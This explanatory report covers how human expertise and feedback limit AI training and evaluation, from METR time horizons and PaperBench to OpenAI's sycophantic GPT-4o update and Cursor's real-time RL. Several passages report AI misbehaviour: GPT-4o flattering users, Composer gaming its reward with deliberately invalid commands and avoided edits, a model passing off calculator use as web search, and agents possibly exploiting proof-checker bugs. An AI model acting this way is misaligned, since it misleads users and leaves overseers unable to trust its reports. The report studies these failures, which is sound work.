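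The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a compromise in which people label the difficult cases and AI labels the rest. If 5% of a 100,000-pair batch goes to people, the human workload falls from 5,000 hours to 250. The waiting time may fall by much less, because the batch isn't complete until the last human label arrives. A developer can avoid that delay by training on the AI labels first and adding the human ones later. The textbook also predicts that AI feedback will never fully replace human data. That seems likely for labels of people's tastes, but harder to defend for labels of correctness, because better models keep reducing the number of cases that need a person.

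### Experts who write the tasks

Programs that score answers have increased the demand for tasks to score. A *training environment* is a simulated setting, such as a copy of a company's software, in which a model can act and a program or judge can reward the result. Someone has to design the tasks and decide what counts as success. For work that no program can check, an expert can write a rubric, which lists specific criteria for an AI judge, much like the statements in OpenAI's safety rules.

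Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on outside data rose to billions of dollars a year within two years. They also spend tens of billions on computing power, and some guesses put the share of that used to produce data at about 20%. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that human expertise is a severe bottleneck. For example, his company needs expert red teamers to train models against hidden malicious instructions, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warned that going too fast would "just produce slop". He sells this expertise and so benefits from its scarcity, but a shortage of top security experts is easy to believe.

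Tasks also go out of date, but for a different reason than preference labels. DeepSeek's training method compares each attempt with the average of the 16 attempts at the same question. If all 16 are correct, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from them. This almost never happens at a 50% success rate, but it happens for 44% of questions at a 95% success rate and for 85% at 99%. As a model improves, fewer problems remain useful for training it, and somebody has to provide harder ones.

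But experts can write those problems before the model that will train on them is built. Meta's annotators, by contrast, couldn't judge the fifth version's replies until that version existed. For tasks of this kind, a company no longer has to wait for people between rounds of training unless its stock of problems runs out. The limit is mainly how many problems experts can write, and a company can raise that number by spending more and hiring more experts, where they exist.

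AI can also write more of the tasks. For example, a model can generate many maths problems and keep those whose answers prove correct. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects this approach to achieve a lot. He told Transformer that AI could learn mostly in digital environments and might need only a small sample of human tasks to confirm that its skills carry over to other fields. He expects the market to find a way to make this work.

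Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disagrees. He points out that AI research depends on skills such as choosing experiments, coordinating many projects and running huge computing clusters, and that much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use the new data would take longer still. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field.

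The disagreement is about how much data a model needs to learn a new job. Experts can supply a few hundred examples in days, if that is enough. But if the model needs examples of whole projects, the delay depends on how long those projects last, no matter how many experts the developer hires. Verifiable rewards work best when an attempt takes minutes and has a clear result, whereas a research manager may not learn for a year whether a decision was right.

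Developers of ordinary chatbots can also collect thumbs-up ratings from users. These ratings cost almost nothing, arrive continuously, and come from the people whose opinions the developer wants, but they measure only whether a user liked a reply at that moment.

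## Expert grading and human baselines in tests of frontier models

A developer that trains on AI feedback still has to test whether the new model does better work than the old one. A program can mark a multiple-choice test in seconds, but a harder test can need experts to write the tasks, attempt them as a human baseline, and grade the answers that no program can mark.

Human baselines take longer to measure as tasks get longer. If a task takes an expert 40 hours, measuring the baseline takes at least 40 hours, and hiring more experts doesn't reduce that delay.

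As with training tasks, experts can do all of this except the grading before the model exists. A developer can also compare a new model with the previous one without a human baseline. Human baselines are more useful for judging how close a model is to replacing a researcher, which matters for forecasts and safety policies. A missing baseline therefore leaves people less sure what a model can do, but it rarely stops the next training run.

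### METR's search for longer tasks

METR, the nonprofit that estimated Anthropic's acceleration, measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the time people need for a task, the model's chance of success is roughly

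*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its **50% time horizon**. With *h* at two hours and *b* at 1, a model would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Many of the human times come from two sets of tasks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in AI research engineering, on which 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. HCAST has 189 mostly shorter tasks, for which METR collected 563 human attempts totaling more than 1,500 hours. Together, the two sets of attempts took about one person's working year. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

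A set of tasks like this becomes less useful as models improve. According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and the best models could already do many of them, so METR was building longer ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning it had too few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. The set had about 230 tasks at the time of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), but very few were long.

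METR needs tasks that a model fails, because otherwise it can't tell where the model's ability ends. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

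The longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. The table extends that calculation to 50 tasks with three attempts at each.

| Length of each task | Human work | Cost at $50 an hour | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 150 hours | $7,500 | 1 hour |
| 8 hours | 1,200 hours | $60,000 | 1 day |
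| 40 hours | 6,000 hours | $300,000 | 1 week |
| 160 hours | 24,000 hours | $1.2 million | 4 weeks |

The last column assumes that 150 experts all start at once and all succeed. METR uses only the successful attempts, so if half the experts failed, each usable completion time would cost about twice as much. An AI company could easily afford that, but it might not find enough experts. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on a task lasting several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs.

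Running the tests is also slow, partly because of the human work involved. METR runs an agent six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs in all. This should take around a day, but in practice it takes at least one to two weeks. Some of that time goes to setting up the model and dealing with broken infrastructure and faulty tasks. METR's staff also have to check runs that its programs or reviewers have flagged for possible cheating by the agent.

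METR has since tried a cheaper baseline, using a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. Instead of paying people to compete, METR interviewed two frequent contributors about how long their improvements took. Their answers implied about 16 hours of work, or $2,400, for each 1% gain in speed. METR then ran agents on the same problem and estimated the budget at which hiring people becomes the better choice. After spending more than $10,000, METR put that budget at between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model.

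Estimating the human cost from two interviews takes far less time than a month of paid attempts, but METR warns that the true cost could be much higher or lower. The method is more reliable for comparing models, because an error in the human cost affects all of them in the same direction. It also works best where progress comes in small, regular steps, since two interviews can't establish the usual cost of a breakthrough.

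### Replicating papers and grading the attempts

PaperBench, a test from OpenAI, requires an agent to reproduce the results of a machine learning paper without seeing its authors' code. To build it, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) chose 20 papers and worked with one of the original authors of each to write a rubric with hundreds of small requirements, 8,316 in total. An expert can check one requirement in less than 15 minutes, but grading a single attempt by hand took tens of hours.

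Grading the 646 runs behind the published results by hand, at 20 hours each, would have taken about six and a half working years. Starace and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead, at about $66 a run, or $43,000 in total. To test such judges, they graded several partial replications by hand and compared the judges' grades with their own. The judge they chose, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, matched the human grade on 83% of requirements, compared with 48% for random guessing. Its F1 score, which falls with both undeserved passes and missed ones, was also 0.83. A judge based on the larger o1 had an F1 score of 0.84 but cost $830 a run.

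With an 83% agreement rate, final scores can still be off by more than 17%. Suppose an attempt meets 20% of the requirements, and the judge is wrong about 17% of those it met and 17% of those it didn't. The attempt would score 30%, because most of the judge's mistakes would be passing requirements that the attempt didn't meet. The real judge must have made this mistake less often on weak attempts, since some models scored below 5%. But a developer would need to know which mistakes a judge makes, as well as how many, before trusting a small difference between two models.

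The rubrics still required a lot of work from experts. Each took several weeks from a first reading of the paper to final approval, and Starace and colleagues had trouble training other people to write good ones. Once a rubric exists, though, the judge can use it to grade every later model.

The human baseline took longer to collect than its working hours suggest. Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning worked part-time on four of the papers, and had four weeks to make progress. After 48 hours of work, the best attempts averaged 41.4% on three of the papers, compared with 26.6% for o1. But o1 led in the early hours, and people overtook it only after about 24 hours of work, so a comparison that stopped after one working day would have favored o1.

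### Experts who disagree with each other

In *PaperBench*, a judge compares each attempt with a detailed checklist, but a lot of professional work has no such checklist. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as making spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own past work. Each task takes a professional seven hours on average. The professionals' work also provided the baseline, so OpenAI didn't have to wait for somebody else to attempt every task.

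Other professionals then compared that work with a model's, without knowing which was which, and took more than an hour per comparison on average. For a subset of 220 tasks, OpenAI collected three attempts from each model and had three people grade each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. Grading each model would therefore take one person about a working year, although ranking several pieces of work together could reduce that time. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of seven models, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

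OpenAI also trained a model to imitate the graders. It agreed with a human grader 66% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random grading would produce 50% agreement, so the automatic grader achieved about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. It came close to matching the experts, but no grader could do much better than 71% on this measure because the experts disagree about what makes a piece of work good.

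The automatic grader agreed with people less often when it judged capable OpenAI models. It was based on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that models often favour their own answers. This bias does the most harm when a developer compares its own newest models, which is the comparison it most often needs to make. The grader also couldn't grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which needed internet access or programming languages that it couldn't run. OpenAI made the grader available to outsiders but still recommends expert grading.

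### When the answer key is wrong

Asking for a number instead of a report avoids most disputes about quality. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. A typical problem would take a leading expert a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. A formula can take many equivalent forms, so the researchers gave the agents values for every quantity, which allowed a program to grade the answers by comparing the final numbers.

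OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3. At first it seemed to have missed several more, but when the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every such case. This kind of check happens only when the answers disagree, so it would miss a mistake that Astra and the specialist both made, though two mistaken calculations will rarely produce the same long number.

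Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 5 answers in the key to a 100-question test are wrong. A model that answers half the questions correctly will lose about 52 marks, only two or three of them because of the key, while a model that answers every question correctly will lose five marks, all because of the key. Without an expert to check the key, a developer could spend months trying to fix weaknesses that the model doesn't have.

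Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty and graduate researchers review the apparent mistakes of leading models on six physics tests. On the three tests drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 apparent mistakes they reviewed were due to faults in the question, the reference answer or the grading. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because its answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

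On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 32% to 88% after the review. The two figures cover different sets of questions, because the reviewers had the time and expertise to examine only 56 of the 70 problems, and dropped two they couldn't repair. On four of the other tests, they checked only questions where every attempt by the model had been marked wrong. They would therefore have missed wrong answers that were marked correct, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Even so, faulty tests had clearly made the models look much worse at physics than they were.

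AI can reduce the work of building better tests. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) describes a process in which models help to draft physics tasks and grading criteria, and experts review them. Someone must also reproduce the expected result before a task enters the test. But *PHYRD* (2026) points out that in theoretical physics, a correct number doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. More *PHYRD* problems from new research are planned, and each will need checks of its premises, reference derivation and scoring criteria.

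### Code that passes its tests

A program can grade software by running the code and checking whether it works, but such automatic tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to specify. METR found that agents' scores dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A software project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, also has to consider whether other people can understand the code, whether it fits the rest of the project, and whether the benefit justifies the extra complexity.

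The NanoGPT contest has an unusually clear target, since a change either makes training faster or doesn't. Even there, METR thinks only about 70% of the best models' contributions would meet the maintainer's standard. This is a rough figure from one small project, but it means someone still has to read every change that passes to find the bad ones.

A program can catch some false successes without a person's help. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest result will often keep a lucky one. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress on NanoGPT, but METR reran their final versions and found no improvement over the starting point. A program can do these reruns if it has enough chips.

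### A 17-million-line proof, certified in a day

On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was about 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean. A person reading one line every ten seconds would need about 24 working years to finish it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the next day.

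*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because each step either follows from those rules or doesn't, nobody has to run an experiment or wait to see how people react. Longer proofs take people hardly any more work to check, because they only need to read the statement being proved. In METR's tests, by contrast, a task that is ten times as long takes ten times as much human work to measure.

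Someone does need to read that statement carefully. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. The more dangerous error is to write a true statement that is easier to prove than the one people care about, because Lean will accept a proof of the easier statement.

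Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two programs to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent proof checkers accepted the result.

One of those checkers, con-leche, had only just become available. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes starting work on the problem in July, after AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted. Con-leche comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof. The one-day certification therefore relied on months of work on checkers and years of work on the library.

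Other theorems will take longer if their definitions aren't in the library yet. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem about symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

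Certification also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians can use the result immediately, but they can't apply its methods elsewhere until people or AI systems extract them from the code.

### Research steered by automatic scores

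Programs can measure an ability quickly when success can be defined in advance and the result appears soon after the attempt. For example, they can check whether an agent proved a given theorem, calculated the right number or made a small training run faster. Judging whether a report would satisfy a client, or whether a code change is worth maintaining, still takes expert time or a model that imitates experts imperfectly. Skill at choosing research problems is even harder to measure. Chandra and colleagues found agents poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proved too hard, and thought the agents lacked physicists' taste in problems, but this was an impression from experience that they couldn't quantify.

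Automatic measurement can also be slow. METR notes that the value of a new pre-training method may become clear only after a developer has spent millions of dollars on computing power. A program can do the grading in that case, but the developer still has to wait for chips.

Suppose a developer has 200 possible changes to its training method. Automatic tests can score all of them overnight. If experts needed 100 one-hour comparisons to judge each change, they would take 20,000 hours. The developer will probably use the automatic scores to choose the best five and have experts judge only those, which takes 500 hours. By then, the developer will have discarded any change that improves only qualities that experts notice and the tests miss. After many such rounds, the models will have improved most at whatever the tests measure.

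METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration already depends mostly on tests with clear answers. Lee expects a growing gap between the abilities people can measure and the ones they care about. The gap will be small if training a model on proofs and code also makes it a better judge of research. There is reason to expect some of this improvement, since both kinds of work need careful reasoning, but cheap tests can be poor predictors of even closely related skills. Starace and colleagues made a cheaper version of *PaperBench* that grades an agent's code without running it. For o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the cheaper version accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in full *PaperBench* scores.

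A shortage of expert graders is more likely to misdirect AI research than to stop it. Developers can use automatic scores to choose changes while they wait for the experts, and may not discover until much later that they chose the wrong ones.

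## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what developers learn from users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version had done well in automatic tests and the users who tried it liked it, but some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was off. Within days it was clear that the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it. The testers' judgement was slow and hard to quantify, but it had picked up a problem that the faster measurements missed.

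### How the flattery got into the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Teams test many small changes to training separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model. The April version combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

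Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited *sycophancy* (flattering people or agreeing with them to please them).

For example, suppose an honest reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The honest reply has the higher weighted average as long as the ratings carry less than a third of the weight. Two changes that each give the ratings 20% of the weight are harmless separately, but together they raise it to 40%, and training starts to favour flattery.

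In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. One expert told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might help a little, but that solving the problem would require bigger changes in how companies develop and train models.

### What the testers noticed

OpenAI checked the new version in four ways. Automatic tests covered personality and abilities such as maths and coding, and safety tests checked for dangerous answers. Internal experts also spent a lot of time talking to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares randomly chosen users who get the new version with users who still have the old one.

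The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that this version, known internally as HH, won because its users came back more often. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

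Accounts differ on what the testers warned about. OpenAI says some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. According to The Decoder, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone did call HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If The Decoder is right, managers overruled a correct diagnosis, not just the vague unease that OpenAI describes.

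OpenAI had some reason to distrust its testers' unease. The newsletter Interconnects points out that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them. For example, if testers felt uneasy about 5 updates in 20, and only one of those five had a serious fault, holding each of the five for a week would delay four good updates to stop one bad one. That may still be worthwhile for a product with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had then.

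| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use, and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
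| Tuesday 29 April | Published its first account |
| Friday 2 May | Published a fuller account and new launch rules |

One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

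Running the A/B test for longer might not have helped, because flattery can make people rate a reply highly and come back. Another month of the same measurements could have made the new version look even better. The testers noticed a problem that nobody had built a measure for. Users made it obvious in about two days, but only after OpenAI had released the faulty model to everyone.

OpenAI responded by giving human judgement more power over releases. It now treats behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. The company doesn't say how much time these steps add, but even an extra week of testing would probably have done less harm than the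 faulty release.

### How many users an A/B test needs

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a rule of thumb for the number of users in each group:

*n* = 16σ²/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect, and σ² is the variance of whatever it measures. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, such as whether a user returns, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

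The 16 comes from two conventions. Even if the two versions are equally good, the groups' averages will differ by chance, typically by about one standard error, which is σ√(2/*n*). To limit false alarms to 5%, the company ignores any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. A real difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold to be detected 80% of the time. So δ must equal 2.8 × σ√(2/*n*), and solving for *n* gives 15.7σ²/δ², which Kohavi and colleagues round up to 16.

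If half of all users come back the next day, detecting a change of half a percentage point requires 16 × 0.25 / 0.005², or 160,000, users in each group. Both groups together would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. OpenAI could fill both groups in about half a day by enrolling 1% of its users as they arrived.

Rare harms take far more users to detect. Detecting a 10% increase in a harm that affects one user in 10,000 takes about 16 million users in each group, and someone has to recognise the harm when it happens. For most other measures, a large service has more than enough users.

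Agents could make A/B test results less reliable by proposing many weak ideas. Kohavi and colleagues estimate that when 10% of tested ideas are real improvements, as reported for Netflix and Booking.com, 22% of the apparent winners are false. By the same formula, if only 2% were real improvements, about 60% of the apparent winners would be false. A company can catch most of these by testing the winners again, but it then has to wait for a second round of user data.

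### Effects that take weeks to appear

*Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) treats the length of a test as a separate question from its size, and mentions tests that run for weeks or months. Testing whether people still use a chatbot after seven days takes seven days, so a developer that waits for the result before training each new version can release at most 52 versions a year. With a 30-day measure, it can release at most 12.

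Changes in people's habits or beliefs can take longer still. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had begun to receive worrying emails about users' conversations by March 2025, before the April update, so that update can't explain all of the harm. The Decoder also says that OpenAI went back to the March version, which had its own problems with sycophancy. (Another account, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, says it restored a version from November 2024.)

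A company can release a model or train the next one without waiting a month to learn how people feel about it. It can also test many versions at once on different users. Improving a model's coding or mathematics doesn't require this feedback, so the wait does little to slow research into those abilities. The wait matters more when deciding how a chatbot should treat people, because a company that skips it may move in the wrong direction for several versions.

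### A new version every five hours at Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gets useful feedback from people much faster. Its code-completion model, Tab, suggests changes as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each one within seconds. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor first trained Tab on these responses while people were using it, and found the method highly effective. In 2026, Cursor extended the method to Composer, a coding agent model.

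Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from people's work with the current version of Composer and turns their reactions into rewards. It uses these rewards to train the model, then runs automatic tests to check that the model hasn't become worse at anything important. Cursor then releases the new version and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours. Because each version learns from reactions to its own output, Cursor largely avoids the stale labels that slowed Anthropic's and Meta's weekly rounds of RLHF.

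In A/B tests of one Composer model, the share of its edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but small gains are enough for a company that can repeat the process several times a day.

Most users react within an hour of an edit, so waiting for them takes up only part of the five hours. The rest goes to gathering enough data, training and testing. But Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks and get feedback from users only every few hours or less often, so better agents would make this kind of human feedback slower. The feedback will also be clearer, because people will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

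Composer also learned to score well without doing good work. Cursor originally threw out examples in which the model gave a tool an invalid command. Composer learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a bad score for them. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

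Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done. This argument is more convincing for code than for conversation. A programmer often finds out quickly that a change doesn't work, while someone who gets flattering advice about a relationship may be happy with it for months. Even for code, automatic tests miss some of what users value. When it released Composer 2.5, Cursor said that existing benchmarks don't do a good job of capturing a model's communication style or how much effort it puts into a task, although both matter in real use.

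### Simulated users

A developer could avoid waiting for people by having an AI play the user. The developer can run thousands of these conversations overnight, but they are useful only if the AI behaves enough like a real person.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop, and an AI normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customers instead, on 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users. They scored each simulated user from 0 to 100 on how closely its messages, results and ratings matched people's. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

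The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They gave all the details at once, and they were more polite and complained less than real people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people, but up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

Results also depend on which AI plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the simulated user, and the agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then recruited people in four countries for a smaller set of tasks. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39% of the time with Americans. On the hardest tasks, where it had failed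 all five attempts with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans, though part of that gap may be luck because five attempts is a small sample. Overall, the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Better assistants don't make better simulated users, according to a 2025 study by Naous and colleagues that Zhou and colleagues cite. One plausible reason is that developers train assistants to be clear, patient and thorough, and users are often none of these. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. On a scale where identical behaviour scores 0, two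 sets of real users were 0.03 apart on coding, while the closest simulator was 0.25 away from real users. Larger models were closer to real users in only some model families.

Training a model to imitate users helps in some settings but may not carry over to others. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained this way, was nearly the closest to real people in the coding conversations but scored only 46.9 out of 100 in the customer service tests. Instructions also have limits. Simulated searchers in *AutoSim* (2026) wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real ones. Changing the instructions could shorten the messages, but another program could still easily tell them from real messages.

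Simulated users look more useful for choosing which ideas to test on real users. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had an AI use profiles based on real shoppers' behaviour to predict the results of 40 past A/B tests of web designs. It correctly predicted the direction of the result in 75% of tests that measured clicks and 80% of those that measured subscriptions. An earlier system was right in 67% of a different set of 47 tests.

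Those figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Benomar and colleagues left out tests with unclear results, and used the same 40 tests to choose the best of four ways of asking the question and to produce the figures. The margin of error is also large, with only 20 tests of each kind. But even an imperfect forecast can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a company has 100 ideas, of which 10 are good, and the AI is right about 80% of both the good and the bad ones. It would recommend 26 ideas for a real test, including 8 of the 10 good ones. The company would run about a quarter as many tests and miss two good ideas, though each remaining test would take as long as before. *AgentA/B* (2025), which sends simulated shoppers to live websites, is also meant to complement tests with real users rather than replace them.

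### Replayed conversations and predicted satisfaction

Another substitute uses real users' messages without observing how those users would react to the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations and replacing the old model's last reply with one from the new model. Automatic graders then look for bad behaviour and estimate how common it will be after release.

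OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before release and later compared them with the actual rates. Across all the models it studied, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a problem that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, the forecast might have been 15. The largest errors were about ten times bigger. The method can't measure anything rarer than once in 200,000 messages.

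Replaying conversations would probably have exposed GPT-4o's flattery before release, because it was common enough to appear in a modest sample. Someone would still have had to ask a grader to look for sycophancy, or run a search broad enough to find it. OpenAI identified one new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, in which a model used a browser as a calculator but presented this as a web search. OpenAI says its automated search would have found this behaviour. But each replay ends with the new model's reply, so it can't show how the user would have answered or whether they would have come to rely on the chatbot.

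A developer could also have an AI predict how satisfied people will be. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate customer service conversations that the participants had also rated. It rated the agent as much more human than they did and greatly overestimated how much they would want to use it again. A developer relying on such ratings in April 2025 might have been even more confident about releasing the flattering model.

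Such predictions would be more useful if developers trained the AI on what people did later. A company could follow some users for 90 days, then train a model to forecast their behaviour on day 90 from their first day of messages. It could then score each new version after one day. But a new version might flatter people in a way that makes the forecasts wrong, and the company would need another 90 days to find out. At Cursor's pace, it would have released 432 more versions by then. The company could limit the damage by keeping a small group of users on an older version for the full 90 days and comparing them with everyone else.

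## Trials with human participants: biology novices and software developers

To find out whether a chatbot would enable an untrained person to grow human cells in a laboratory, researchers have to run an **uplift study**, in which they recruit people, give AI to a randomly chosen half and compare the two groups. A/B tests on the chatbot's existing users can't answer this question.

Trials need human participants because a person has to ask the model useful questions, recognise its wrong answers and carry out its advice by hand. Luca Righetti notes in an essay for METR (2026) that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner with o3 could do the experiments, and Righetti helped run a trial that summer.

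### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, tried to teach themselves molecular biology. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

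Three core tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and use cells to produce a virus that can't replicate by itself. They also did a warm-up task, handling tiny volumes of liquid, and an extra task, measuring RNA. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use, and the scientists who judged their samples didn't know which group each came from.

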